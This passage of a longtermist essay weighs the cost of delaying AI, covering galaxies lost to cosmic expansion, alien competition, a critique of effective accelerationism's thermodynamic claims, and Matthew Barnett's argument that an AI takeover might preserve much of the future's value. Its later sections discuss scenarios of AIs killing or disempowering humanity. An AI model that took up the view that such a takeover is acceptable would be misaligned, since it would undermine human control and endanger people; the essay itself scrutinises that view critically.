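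Other dangers are a far better reason to hurry. On Ord's estimates from the section on state risk, a year of waiting carries about a 1 in 1,100 chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. That expected loss is more than four million times as large as the one part in five billion lost to receding galaxies. Even natural dangers alone, at 1 in 870,000 a year, would outweigh the loss from receding galaxies several thousand times over. For a delay of years or decades, r is therefore so close to 1 that a policymaker can leave it out of the formula.

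### Advancements and speed-ups

In Ord's framework, the value of the future is the area under a curve. Delay could lose more of that value if it prevented a speed-up rather than an advancement. An advancement only moves the curve earlier, whereas a speed-up makes progress permanently faster, so that civilisation achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

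Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) explains that the value of an advancement depends on what eventually ends civilisation. For example, a civilisation might have five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of value in turn. A sixth year would have been worth 6.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 15 |
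| Everything a year earlier, end date fixed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | – | 20 |
| Everything a year earlier, end included | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | – | 14 |
| A year's delay, end date fixed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | 11 |
| A year's delay, end included | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 16 |

If the end date is fixed, the advancement replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 6. If the end also comes a year earlier, civilisation skips the first year and gains nothing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

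The end could come at a fixed date, as with the sun burning out or an asteroid strike. It could also depend on progress, which might lead to a fatal invention, use up resources too early, or allow bureaucracy or decadence to build up. Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely. He thinks economists overlook the problem because their models usually let progress continue forever, so bringing it forward always counts as a gain.

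Advancing everything is good on average if the chance that the end date is fixed exceeds the value of a year now divided by the value of a year at the end. In the example, this threshold is one in six. If a year at the end would be a million times as good as this one, the chance only has to exceed one in a million. The cosmic argument is stronger here because human progress doesn't affect when stars and galaxies disappear. In Bostrom's calculation, civilisation reaches its full size sooner, while the stars still fade at the usual time.

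A beneficial advancement can still add little value. For example, a future might last a million years and be worth 1 unit a year today, 60 on average and 100 at the end. If the end date is fixed, a one-year advancement adds 99 units to a total of 60 million, or less than two parts in a million. A permanent 1 percent speed-up adds about 396,000 units, or 0.7 percent. If the speed-up also brings the end forward, it instead reduces the total by about 1 percent.

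Treating faster AI as a speed-up would therefore give a much larger number. But if AI would arrive later anyway and raise the rate of progress just as much, building it sooner is only an advancement. Ord makes the same point about farming. People invented it independently in at least five places, so whoever farmed first probably only brought its benefits forward. Similarly, a ten-year pause in AI loses ten years of progress but doesn't slow progress over the next million years.

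### Value that keeps growing until the end

A year's delay would lose a much larger share of future value if value kept growing exponentially until a fixed end date. At 2 percent annual growth, the delay would lose about 2 percent of the total, however long the future lasted. A pause would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a successful AI transition from 80 percent to about 81.6 percent.

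Such growth can't last over cosmic timescales. At 2 percent a year, value would multiply by 10^86 in 10,000 years. Ord estimates the total energy of the reachable universe as equivalent to 10^53 kilograms, which is less than the mass of 10^80 atoms. To reach that value, each atom would need to provide about a million times as much value as all of present civilisation.

Ord suggests that growth is more realistically proportional to the cube of time, because a civilisation spreading in all directions fills a sphere. A year's delay then loses a share of about 4 ÷ T, where T is the length of the future in years. If T is 10 billion, the loss is one part in 2.5 billion. Letting a tiny probability of limitless exponential growth dominate the calculation because of its vast payoff would justify letting almost any speculation decide policy.

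*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* gives a different argument for acting as if civilisation's end date is fixed. A civilisation that destroys itself probably hadn't spread far, governed itself badly and died young, so its future held little value. Most of the value therefore lies in futures that last until some outside cause ends them, and in those futures faster progress helps. The essay concedes that self-destruction might be 15 times as likely while the longer futures are only 10 times as valuable, and that faster progress might make self-destruction more likely.

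By the rule above, odds of 15 to 1 would favour progress only if a year just before a fixed end date was worth more than 16 times as much as this one. In a civilisation of many galaxies, a year would easily be worth more than that. But the rule only settles whether an advancement is good. The essay's second concession is more damaging, because if most value lies in futures where humanity survives its own technology, even a tiny increase in the chance of self-destruction loses more value than a year's head start gains.

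### Competition with alien civilisations

Competition between countries for space affects who holds its resources, as discussed in the section on lock-in, but aliens could reduce the amount left for humanity as a whole. Bostrom noted in 2003 that the larger a region of space is, the less certain it is that nobody else will have settled it first.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, offer a way to estimate how soon that might happen. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another such civilisation displaces it. Their model has three parameters:

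- how often grabby civilisations arise, which they estimate by treating humanity's date as a typical one
- how fast they expand, which must be close to the speed of light, since slower ones would probably be visible in the sky
- how steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time, which depends on how many very unlikely steps evolution must take

Hanson and colleagues developed their model of grabby civilisations to explain why humans appeared so early. If life needs several unlikely steps and many planets stay habitable for tens of billions of years or longer, over 99 percent of advanced life should appear later than now. Grabby civilisations would explain our early arrival because they fill the universe and prevent others from arising, so a civilisation like ours would have to appear before the universe is full. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control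 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that humanity could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

If that is right, humanity's share of space is at most about a 670th of Ord's 20 billion galaxies, but delay loses a larger proportion of it. Suppose two civilisations expand towards each other at the same speed and meet T years from now. If one starts a year later, the meeting point moves towards it by half a year's travel. Ignoring cosmic expansion, the late starter loses roughly 3/(2T) of its space.

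| Time until the meeting | Share lost per year of delay | Share lost in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion years | 1 in 1.3 billion | 0.08% |
| 200 million years | 1 in 130 million | 0.75% |
| 20 million years | 1 in 13 million | 7.5% |

The first two rows cover the range that Hanson and colleagues give, and the loss in them is about 4 to 40 times what cosmic expansion alone would cause. This would be a reasonable objection to the million-year reflection that MacAskill once suggested. It is still a very weak objection to a ten-year pause, because even in the last row the pause would be worthwhile if it improved the odds of success by one part in a million.

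The estimates are also speculative. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expanding civilisations would be easy to see, because machines might spread quietly. Ord describes how they could postpone visible activity in each galaxy until its light can no longer reach anyone outside the settled region. If aliens hide this way, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence of how fast they expand or how near they are.

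The loss from delay also depends on what aliens would do with the space. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* proposes a "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" that human and alien civilisations would use resources about equally well. If aliens create 80 percent as much value per galaxy as humans would, then losing a galaxy to them loses only a fifth of the value humans would have created there. The loss from human extinction by disease is smaller for the same reason, because aliens might eventually settle the empty region. This may not be true of an AI takeover, since the AI could seize the region and keep the aliens out. If that AI created nothing of value, the presence of aliens would be a reason to worry more about misaligned AI and less about arriving late.

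In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Naudé (2023) recommends accelerating AI as a precaution against hostile aliens. He argues that any advanced aliens humanity meets will probably be AIs, and that they might attack first out of fear or take the solar system for its resources. But if the aliens are equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 200 million years, the chance that they come during a given ten-year pause is one in 20 million. The two threats also call for different responses. If civilisations destroy any rival they notice, the safest policy is to stay quiet, and a rapid expansion across the galaxy would be hard to hide.

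### A delay that never ends

Cosmic expansion puts three galaxies a year out of reach, but a pause that became permanent would lose nearly all of them. If a ten-year pause had even a 0.1 percent chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss would be about 500,000 times the loss from ten years of expansion. With a 10 percent AI risk, the pause would have to lower that risk by about 0.09 percentage points to offset that expected loss. The chance of a permanent pause is a much stronger argument against delay than the arguments about growth or aliens.

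A permanent ban on AI could itself be an existential catastrophe, so the argument against it is about existential risk rather than waste. Bostrom's advice to minimise existential risk therefore already covers this danger. That advice favours pauses with clear rules for ending them, and it counts against a pause that needs a world government nobody could later remove.

Unlike a permanent ban, a ban that lasted 1,000 years would put only one in five million galaxies out of reach. If other dangers continued at Ord's rate of 0.091 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe over that period would be about 60 percent. People who fear that a pause would drag on therefore have more reason to worry about the state of the world in the meantime than about lost galaxies.

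### Enormous losses and tiny shares

Losing three galaxies a year is enormous by any ordinary standard, and describing the loss as one part in five billion can seem to minimize it. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that the relative reduction in humanity's potential is what matters, though he acknowledges that the loss might seem to demand a desperate rush towards intergalactic travel.

Counting galaxies and comparing shares of the total lead to the same decisions about risk. Suppose a year's delay raises the chance of success by one in a billion. The delay loses about three galaxies but saves an expected 20, which is a billionth of 20 billion. Anyone moved by the loss of three galaxies should therefore be moved more by the expected gain of 20. Comparing shares divides both numbers by the same total, so the gain is still larger than the loss.

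On Bostrom's estimate for biological humans, a year's delay forgoes about 10^21 lives in the local supercluster alone. A longtermist who adds up lives should consider that far worse than any ordinary disaster, so a pause that left every risk unchanged would be a terrible mistake. If two policies are equally safe, this loss is a good reason to choose the faster one.

Someone who ignores very small probabilities might still reject a delay that offered only a one-in-a-billion gain in safety, because the loss of galaxies is certain and the gain is too small to measure. But supporters of a slowdown expect a far larger gain. In the AI Futures Project's example, regulation lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent.

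People who think each extra galaxy adds less value than the one before have even less reason to hurry, because delay loses only the last few galaxies, while extinction loses them all. Effective accelerationists, who claim that the universe favours expansion, should also compare the losses from delay and extinction, unless they expect AI to keep expanding after humanity is gone.

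## The thermodynamic argument of effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationists think physics makes growing, energy-intensive civilisations likely, and that people should help them grow. This argument for developing AI quickly doesn't involve counting future lives or galaxies.

Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google's parent company, announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. Its short name, e/acc, is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that aims to do the most good and has close ties to AI safety research. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists early supporters such as the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator. *Forbes* revealed Verdon's identity in late 2023. By then he had founded Extropic, which designs computer hardware based on thermodynamics.

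Verdon set out the philosophy in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), which he wrote with another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord. The argument has six steps:

1. When an outside source of energy drives matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs and dissipates more of that energy.
2. Life began this way, and evolution, intelligence and markets are further cases of the same process.
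3. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.
5. Variety and competition adapt to change better than central control does.
6. So governments should leave new technologies such as AI largely to the market.

### Free energy, entropy and the Crooks relation

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as lifting a weight or building a cell. A charged battery has plenty of it. Once the battery has run down and warmed the room, the energy still exists, but little of it can do work. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are consistent with what an observer sees, and it rises as energy spreads out. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy almost never falls. Living things stay orderly without breaking this law because they take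 in free energy from food or sunlight and give off heat, which raises the entropy of their surroundings.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* relies on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat released into the surroundings, T is their temperature and k is a constant of nature, so kT is roughly the energy of one molecule's random jostling. A process that releases 5 kT of heat is about 148 times as likely as its reverse. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critical essay on LessWrong, illustrates this with a billiard table. Without friction, a film of a shot would look equally natural played forwards or backwards. With friction, the backwards version would require the atoms of the cloth to return their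 heat to the balls at exactly the right moments.

The Crooks relation compares a process only with its own reverse, so it can't by itself show which of two different processes is more likely. Suppose some matter could change into state B or state C, with these invented probabilities.

| Change | Heat released | Probability forwards | Probability backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| To B | 10 kT | 1% | 0.000045% |
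| To C | 5 kT | 50% | 0.34% |

Both changes obey the relation, yet the one that releases more heat is 50 times less likely.

### What dissipative adaptation shows

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, extended the relation to compare different outcomes. Jeremy England, the physicist whose work e/acc cites, calls the tendency they described dissipative adaptation. For two outcomes B and C, their formula is

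ln [P(B) / P(C)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ,

where each Δ means the value for B minus the value for C.

- Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome, so disordered outcomes are more likely.
- R is the probability of returning to the starting point, which is high when there are few barriers on the way.
- Ψ is the average heat released on the way, divided by kT.
- Φ is a correction for how much that heat varies, so routes that release heat reliably have an advantage.

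The tendency exists in simple systems. In one example, a particle can hop left or right over barriers of equal height, and an outside force raises and lowers the left barrier. If the barriers are 10 kT high, then according to the formulas, a hop to the left is about 27 times as likely as a hop to the right and typically releases about 5 kT of heat.

Verdon claimed on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*) that arrangements of matter that acquire and dissipate more energy are "exponentially more likely". This is true of Ψ if the other terms are equal, in which case an outcome with 5 more units of Ψ is 148 times as likely. But if that outcome also has 20 fewer units of internal entropy, it is about three million times less likely. Perunov and colleagues accept that maximising dissipation alone doesn't predict the likely outcome. They add that a driven system can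 produce much of its heat in futile cycles, which return it to states it has already been in.

Ψ also counts the heat released on the way to a state, not the heat released afterwards. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (Marsh, 2022) describes a simulation by England and two colleagues in which absorbing energy pushed the system into states that were worse at absorbing it. The theory therefore allows a burst of dissipation that ends in something inert, and it gives no general reason to expect a growing civilisation rather than a burnt-out one.

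England himself was cautious about the idea. A commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes a 2015 paper in which England wrote that it "should seem like too simple an idea to be true".

### From molecules to civilisations

Verdon argued in 2023 that living things are thermodynamically favoured because a person produces far more heat than a rock of similar mass. The comparison is correct, but it leaves out what would happen to the energy without the person. The LessWrong essay imagines a tree cut off from everything except sunlight and the exchange of heat. The leaves use some of the light to make sugar, whose energy later becomes heat. If the tree dies, the light heats the soil directly, so about the same amount of heat results.

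The same applies to a whole planet. By the essay's figures, Mercury receives roughly as much total sunlight as Earth and turns it into heat without any life. Whether life arises depends on chemistry, temperature and the available routes from one molecule to another. England's formula covers these factors only through terms that nobody can calculate for a planet, and it has no term for intelligence.

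Very advanced civilisations are a better case for Verdon. If one surrounded its star with solar collectors, it would capture light that would otherwise escape into space and turn it into low-temperature heat, which would produce entropy faster. But black holes produce far more. The essay cites an inventory of the universe's entropy in which supermassive black holes account for more than 10^20 times as much as all the stars. Throwing nutrients into an ordinary stellar black hole would create more entropy than feeding them to bacteria, however many times the bacteria divided. The theory also assumes an outside force that keeps supplying energy, and as far as anyone knows, no such force acts on the universe as a whole.

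Thermodynamics therefore constrains civilisations, but these constraints do not show that civilisations are likely to arise or grow. Any civilisation needs free energy and has to get rid of heat, and a larger one will usually need more energy.

### Whether "favoured" means good

Even if physics did make energy-hungry civilisations probable, it wouldn't follow that people should want them. A reader commenting on the founding text imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nutrient cycle, but that is no reason to let the patient die.

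Verdon answered this kind of objection in a July 2026 interview on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. He argued that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to survive. He said that maximising pleasure leads to slot machines and drugs, so people should aim at survival instead and measure civilisation's progress by the free energy it captures. He prefers this measure because it comes from physics and doesn't favour humans.

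The point about slot machines is a fair objection to valuing only pleasure, but many people who reject that theory value friendship, knowledge or freedom. Verdon's alternative has a similar flaw, because a vast machine that captured starlight only to maintain and enlarge itself would score very highly even if nobody was ever aware of anything. Being measurable doesn't make energy valuable, any more than it makes mass valuable. Although pain probably evolved because it helped animals survive, someone in pain has a reason to want it to stop even when their life isn't in danger.

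The measure also doesn't match the physics. The 2022 text says that the universe favours turning free energy into entropy, but by that standard black holes do better than civilisations. Counting only the energy that a civilisation uses for its upkeep and growth avoids this result, but dissipative adaptation doesn't single out energy used in that way. Verdon has to add that requirement because he values civilisation.

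The link between energy and value is mostly historical. People who use more energy have tended to be richer and healthier, so energy use has been a useful sign of progress. One commenter on the LessWrong essay compares treating it as the goal to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write. The correlation could break down completely if AI systems that people neither controlled nor benefited from used the energy. (The next section considers whether such systems could have moral worth of their own.)

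### Why an inevitable process would need help

According to the movement's manifesto, quoted in Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising*, the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". Verdon likewise told Hsu that progress was inevitable and that people couldn't stop it. But he also warned of a world government that would control all AI and stifle progress. If such a government could stop progress, physics doesn't settle what will happen, and if nobody can stop it, there is no need to campaign against a pause.

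The best reply is that growth is a tendency that can be held back, as a dam holds back water. Verdon seems to mean something like this, since he says you can still choose not to "shoot yourself in the foot" along the way. This makes the position consistent but much weaker as a case against delay. We can't infer from a tendency that has operated for billions of years whether superintelligence should arrive in 2030 or 2040. Most people who want a pause also expect progress to resume, so they aren't proposing that civilisation stay as it is forever, which the founding text calls a recipe for catastrophic failure.

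Verdon also believes in "hyperstition", the idea that expecting a future helps to bring it about. On this view, optimists help create good outcomes, while people who dwell on AI disasters make them more likely. His example is researchers who study dangerous viruses and accidentally release one. Research into dangers can create them, and confidence helps people start companies, but fear also leads people to prevent disasters. And if beliefs can change the future this much, the laws of physics do not determine the outcome.

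Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" rests on two claims, that survival is good and that speed makes it more likely, and neither requires a cosmic purpose. Longtermists can accept the first claim, but to judge the second they have to compare the dangers of waiting with the dangers of hurrying.

Verdon gives the example of an asteroid that destroys a world that chose to slow down. But natural dangers are far too unlikely to justify hurrying, according to the estimates in the section on state risk. Human-made dangers are a better reason to hurry, but estimating their size requires evidence about those dangers, which the theory of dissipative adaptation doesn't provide.

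### Whether unconscious intelligence would lose

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* dismisses the worry that AI might fill the universe with "zombies", highly intelligent systems without consciousness. It claims that such systems would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. It also suggests that consciousness appears automatically once intelligence passes a threshold.

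If consciousness does appear automatically, advanced zombies can't exist, so conscious systems can't outcompete them. If it doesn't, conscious systems win only if consciousness lets them do something that unconscious ones can't do as efficiently. Competition acts on what systems do. If two AI systems behave identically and the unconscious one uses half the energy, the unconscious one has the advantage, and thermodynamics gives no reason to expect otherwise.

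Some powerful but narrow abilities don't seem to need consciousness. Verdon mentions AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which no human can do by thought alone. The LessWrong essay adds that the best possible self-replicator might be mindless. Nobody knows whether general intelligence requires consciousness, so the founding text's claim could be true. But a longtermist who values conscious lives can't rely on competition to produce them, and even conscious winners might have miserable lives.

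### Variety and central control

The steps about competition don't depend on thermodynamics, and many supporters could drop the physics without changing their politics. In 2023 Verdon called e/acc a "very thin cultural framework" that people could adapt. He described its core as the belief that the process that produced humanity is good and should continue. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) endorses the movement's optimism and libertarian politics but suggests that explaining life and consciousness will require new physics.

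On this reading, the real argument is that nobody can predict a complex economy well enough to control it. Regulators use simple models, information becomes less accurate as it passes up a hierarchy, and anyone who corrupts the person at the top controls everything. A society with many companies, technologies and ways of governing can keep whatever works and survive the failure of the rest. This argument is much better than the one from physics, and it is close to Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets and democracy.

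The founding text supports it with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In the text's summary, a population's average fitness improves in proportion to the variance in fitness. A simple version applies to companies. If half of an industry grows by 1 percent a year and half by 3 percent, the faster half gains a larger share of the industry, and average growth initially rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. If the two rates are 0 and 4 percent, average growth rises four times as fast.

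In Fisher's theorem, fitness means success at reproducing, or in this analogy at growing, and a product can grow by harming its users. The theorem covers only inherited differences and the part of the change in average fitness that natural selection causes, so a worsening environment can cancel the gain. Selection also reduces the variance as faster-growing companies take over, and without new entrants the industry ends up with the concentration of power that e/acc opposes.

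Most importantly, the theorem assumes that a failed variant doesn't destroy the others. Variety makes a society more resilient to failures that stay local, but it also increases the risk of a failure that destroys everyone. Suppose 100 laboratories each independently take a 1 percent risk of failure. If a failure ruins only the laboratory responsible, about one fails and the other 99 can learn from it. If any failure would destroy everyone, the chance of disaster is 63 percent.

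Hsu put a version of this objection to Verdon in 2026. He suggested that people worried about AI would welcome as much variety as possible, provided the chance of a terrible outcome for humans stayed very low. Verdon replied that this isn't possible, because removing extreme outcomes would also remove disruptive inventions. His favourite examples are startups and financial markets, but an investor there can usually lose no more than the money invested, which makes it sensible to back many risky companies. Society also often tries to remove only the bad extremes. For example, it requires tests of new medicines but leaves researchers free to invent them. Such rules do prevent some useful inventions, so whether they are justified depends partly on the size of the shared danger.

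Verdon's fear of concentrated power is a stronger reply. He thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capabilities, because a country or company far ahead could dominate everyone else. Open-source AI and widely owned computers would keep capabilities more equal, and defenders could use good AI against bad AI. This works if defence keeps up with attack, but less well if one open model can help someone start a pandemic before others can respond, or if most AI systems share a flaw that turns them against people. The fear of a gap can also support slowing down, since others would have time to catch up if the leading developer stopped.

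Verdon objects to a global pause mainly because enforcing it would require a world government, which would attract people who want power for themselves. He also believes that China and the United States would secretly break any agreement to pause. These are versions of familiar arguments about enforcement and displacement, and neither depends on thermodynamics.

Verdon told Hsu's colleague that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is important. Because little information reaches the top, he argued, governments should send only simple instructions back down, as the US central bank does when it sets a single interest rate. A cap on the computing power used to train AI would be a simple instruction of this kind. But Verdon thinks it is best to have no regulation until people understand how the technology works, and he rejects everything currently proposed.

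According to The New Atlantis, both founders have repeatedly said they support efforts to align AI with human welfare, and bayeslord called reliability engineering valuable. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts more emphasis on safety in a version called d/acc. In *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a 2026 debate with Verdon on the a16z crypto show, he argued for accelerating more carefully to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control.

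## Whether AI successors would preserve the value of the future

Effective accelerationists mostly don't care whether the civilisation that spreads through space is biological. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate about pausing AI, thinks many longtermists have no good reason to care either. In posts on the EA Forum in 2024 and 2025, he argued this from utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, whoever enjoys it.

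### Asteroids and AI takeovers

The argument has four steps:

1. If a huge asteroid kills everyone, no civilisation remains, and the future loses all its value.
2. If AIs kill or permanently disempower humanity, they will probably build a civilisation of their own, which could spread across many galaxies.
3. An impartial utilitarian counts the welfare of any being that has it, whatever its species and whatever it is made of.
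4. So the astronomical stakes that justify great efforts against asteroids don't automatically justify delaying AI.

Longtermists often defend delay with Bostrom's calculation of astronomical waste, but that calculation compares settling space late with leaving the universe empty, not with AIs settling it instead. Barnett compares an AI takeover to the passing of a generation, in which everyone now alive dies and others carry on. He suspects that people who see a takeover as the loss of everything are attached to the human species as a category, which a utilitarian shouldn't be. He still thinks it would be a moral disaster for the people killed.

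*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought essay, gives an example in which a misaligned AI keeps humans alive, as people have kept giant pandas, but creates a future of almost no value. Barnett is interested in the opposite case, where humans are gone and most of the future's value remains.

Barnett concedes that a utilitarian could consistently support delay, since the AIs might lack consciousness, pursue goals that produce less well-being than human ones, or cause immense suffering. But he complains that people who want delay rarely defend any of these premises. One commenter replied that it is also a strong claim that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one, and that Barnett can't shift the burden of proof by calling doubters speciesist. That seems right, because the four steps show that AI welfare would count but not how much of it there would be.

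### How the sums change

Let a human-guided future be worth 1 and a future run by AIs that took over be worth f. If the risk of takeover is p, the expected value of the future is (1 − p) + pf, so the risk lowers the expected value by p(1 − f). The formula in the opening section sets f to zero.

The table uses a takeover risk of 10 percent. The last column also includes Ord's risk of 0.091 percent a year from other dangers, on the assumption that those dangers would leave nothing of value behind and would end once advanced AI arrives, whoever controls it.

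| Value of an AI-run future (f) | Cost of a 10% takeover risk | Fall in that risk needed to justify one more year |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20% | 0.036 points |
| 0 | 10% | 0.082 points |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.17 points |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.90 points |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 9.1 points |
| 1 | Nothing | No fall is enough |
| 1.2 | A gain of 2% | Any fall does harm |

If AIs would create half as much value as humans, a small fall in takeover risk would still be enough to justify delay. Barnett's argument changes the decision only if AIs would create almost as much value as humans, or if the takeover risk is already low. Even if AIs would create 90 percent as much, the fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent in the AI Futures Project's example would justify about 40 years of exposure to the other dangers Ord describes.

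Nobody knows f, so the calculation should use its probability-weighted average, which extreme cases can dominate. Someone who assigns a 50 percent chance to an f of 1, 45 percent to 0 and 5 percent to −5 should use 0.25. If they move 5 percentage points from 0 to a future five times as good as a human-guided one, the average rises to 0.5. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that there is no plausible limit to how bad a future could be, since a civilisation could use its resources to sustain vast numbers of suffering beings. If f were below −9, a 10 percent takeover risk would make the expected value of the future negative. A disaster that ended everything would then be an improvement, so the last column would make no sense.

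A high f also makes other dangers matter more relative to takeover. If f is 0.9, a 1 percent risk of a pandemic that ends civilisation loses as much expected value as a 10 percent risk of takeover. In a 2024 discussion on *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020), a commenter suggested that state risk might therefore justify moving faster even if that made takeover more likely. If f is 1 and waiting brings no other dangers, the only loss from a year's delay is the tiny fraction of galaxies that move out of reach.

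A third option, besides speed and delay, is to make the possible successors better. Another commenter in the thread thought that ensuring AIs were sentient, or improving their well-being if they were, would do far more good than hastening their arrival. With a 10 percent takeover risk, raising f from 0.5 to 0.7 does as much good as cutting the risk to 6 percent.

### Whether AIs would be conscious

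Barnett expects advanced AIs to be conscious. He argues that most theories of consciousness explain it by how a system processes information, which a machine could copy. Consciousness also seems to have evolved more than once. Many people think octopuses are conscious, though their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips might enjoy making them, much as a person enjoys getting a luxury watch.

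A commenter pointed to a difference between brains and current AI. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to let it do both at once. AI developers can separate learning from acting. In the usual training method, an algorithm adjusts the model according to a score that the model never receives, so the model may have no need to feel anything. The commenter put the chance that something like this is right at about 20 percent. If f would be zero in that case, a 20 percent chance of it would lower an estimate of f from 0.9 to 0.72.

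Barnett also points out that AIs would do most of the work in a human-guided future too. Companies would build whichever AIs were cheaper, conscious or not, so alignment might not add much consciousness. This is a good reply to the claim that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones. It doesn't help if no AI can be conscious, because then only a human-guided future would contain anyone conscious.

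Some utilitarians value the satisfaction of preferences rather than conscious experience. On that view, unconscious AIs could still matter if they have preferences. A critic asked whether a thermostat or a plant that grows towards the light has preferences. Barnett thinks the case for AIs having preferences is much clearer, since economic pressure will push developers to build agents with complex aims.

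### Whether AIs would want anything worth having

Even conscious AIs might do little good with a galaxy if they controlled one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher quoted by another commenter in the thread, separates the question of whether an AI can suffer or benefit from the question of whether satisfying its preferences is morally desirable. He thinks the second question matters more for the long-run future, because an AI's preferences determine what happens to everything it controls.

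Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put a similar point to Barnett. He expects most of the future's value to come from people or AIs who set out to create good lives, because deliberate effort could produce far more value from the same computing power than ordinary economic activity does by accident. Barnett replied that an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons does as much good as one that makes another AI equally happy. Greenblatt answered that selfish agents would create far fewer happy beings.

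The value of a future run by AIs relative to one run by humans, f, could depend heavily on the share of resources each would devote to creating good lives. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary activity produces 1 unit of value from a given amount of resources, whoever is in charge, and that deliberately creating good lives produces 1,000. If humans devote 1 percent of their resources to creating good lives and AIs devote none, f is about 0.09. If AIs devote 2 percent, f is about 1.9. But if deliberately creating good lives is only ten times as productive as ordinary activity, f is about 0.92 even when AIs devote nothing to it. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers whether the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times better than nearly all other likely uses, and finds the evidence too weak to say.

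Another critic argued that handing control to AIs is like drawing a new set of values at random. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. In a human-guided future that gives those thousand equal weight, yours has a thousandth of the influence. Its expected share falls to a millionth if AIs draw their values at random from the full million.

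Barnett rejects the idea that AI values would be random. Developers train AIs largely on human writing, so he expects even unaligned ones to share many human moral concepts. Returning to his comparison with cultural change, he also points out that hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. The critic was somewhat worried about future generations too, but expected to have more in common with people who share human biology and culture. Both sides can cite training on human writing, because an AI can understand a moral concept thoroughly without caring about it.

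### Whether humans would do better

Barnett argues that AIs should be compared with humans as they are. People run factory farms, spend most of their money on themselves, and usually want to preserve wild habitats no matter how much the animals in them suffer. Ben Millwood, another participant in the thread, expects that factory farming will end and that humans will eventually do enough good to outweigh the harm, but fears that a typical unaligned AI would seize power for some trivial purpose and take no interest in moral philosophy.

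Greenblatt's hope rests on people reflecting on their values. In a comment on Barnett's 2024 post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he saw some reason to think that others who did this carefully would reach conclusions like his own. He added that the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they describe as altruism, and guessed that the share would grow. Barnett calls it wishful thinking to expect moral arguments to move people that much.

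*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an economic version of Greenblatt's hope. Extra wealth soon stops adding much to a person's own comfort, so even people who care only weakly about doing good might eventually devote most of a very rich civilisation's resources to it. But their idea of good may be misguided, and they could build endless temples to their favourite god. They could also compete without limit to be the richest person alive.

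MacAskill's low expectations of a surviving humanity rest partly on the view, summarised in *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, that the best futures are a very narrow target, which society could miss in subtle ways. This view lowers the value that AIs would have to achieve to match humans, but it doesn't show that they would achieve it. If humans would achieve 10 percent of the possible value and AIs 8 percent, f is 0.8. If the narrow target means that AIs would achieve only 1 percent, f is 0.1, and a takeover loses 90 percent of the value that humans would have achieved.

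A future with only a small fraction of the value of the best possible future can still be very good. A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining such futures as barren, since today's world with all the pain removed might also have only a very small fraction of that value.

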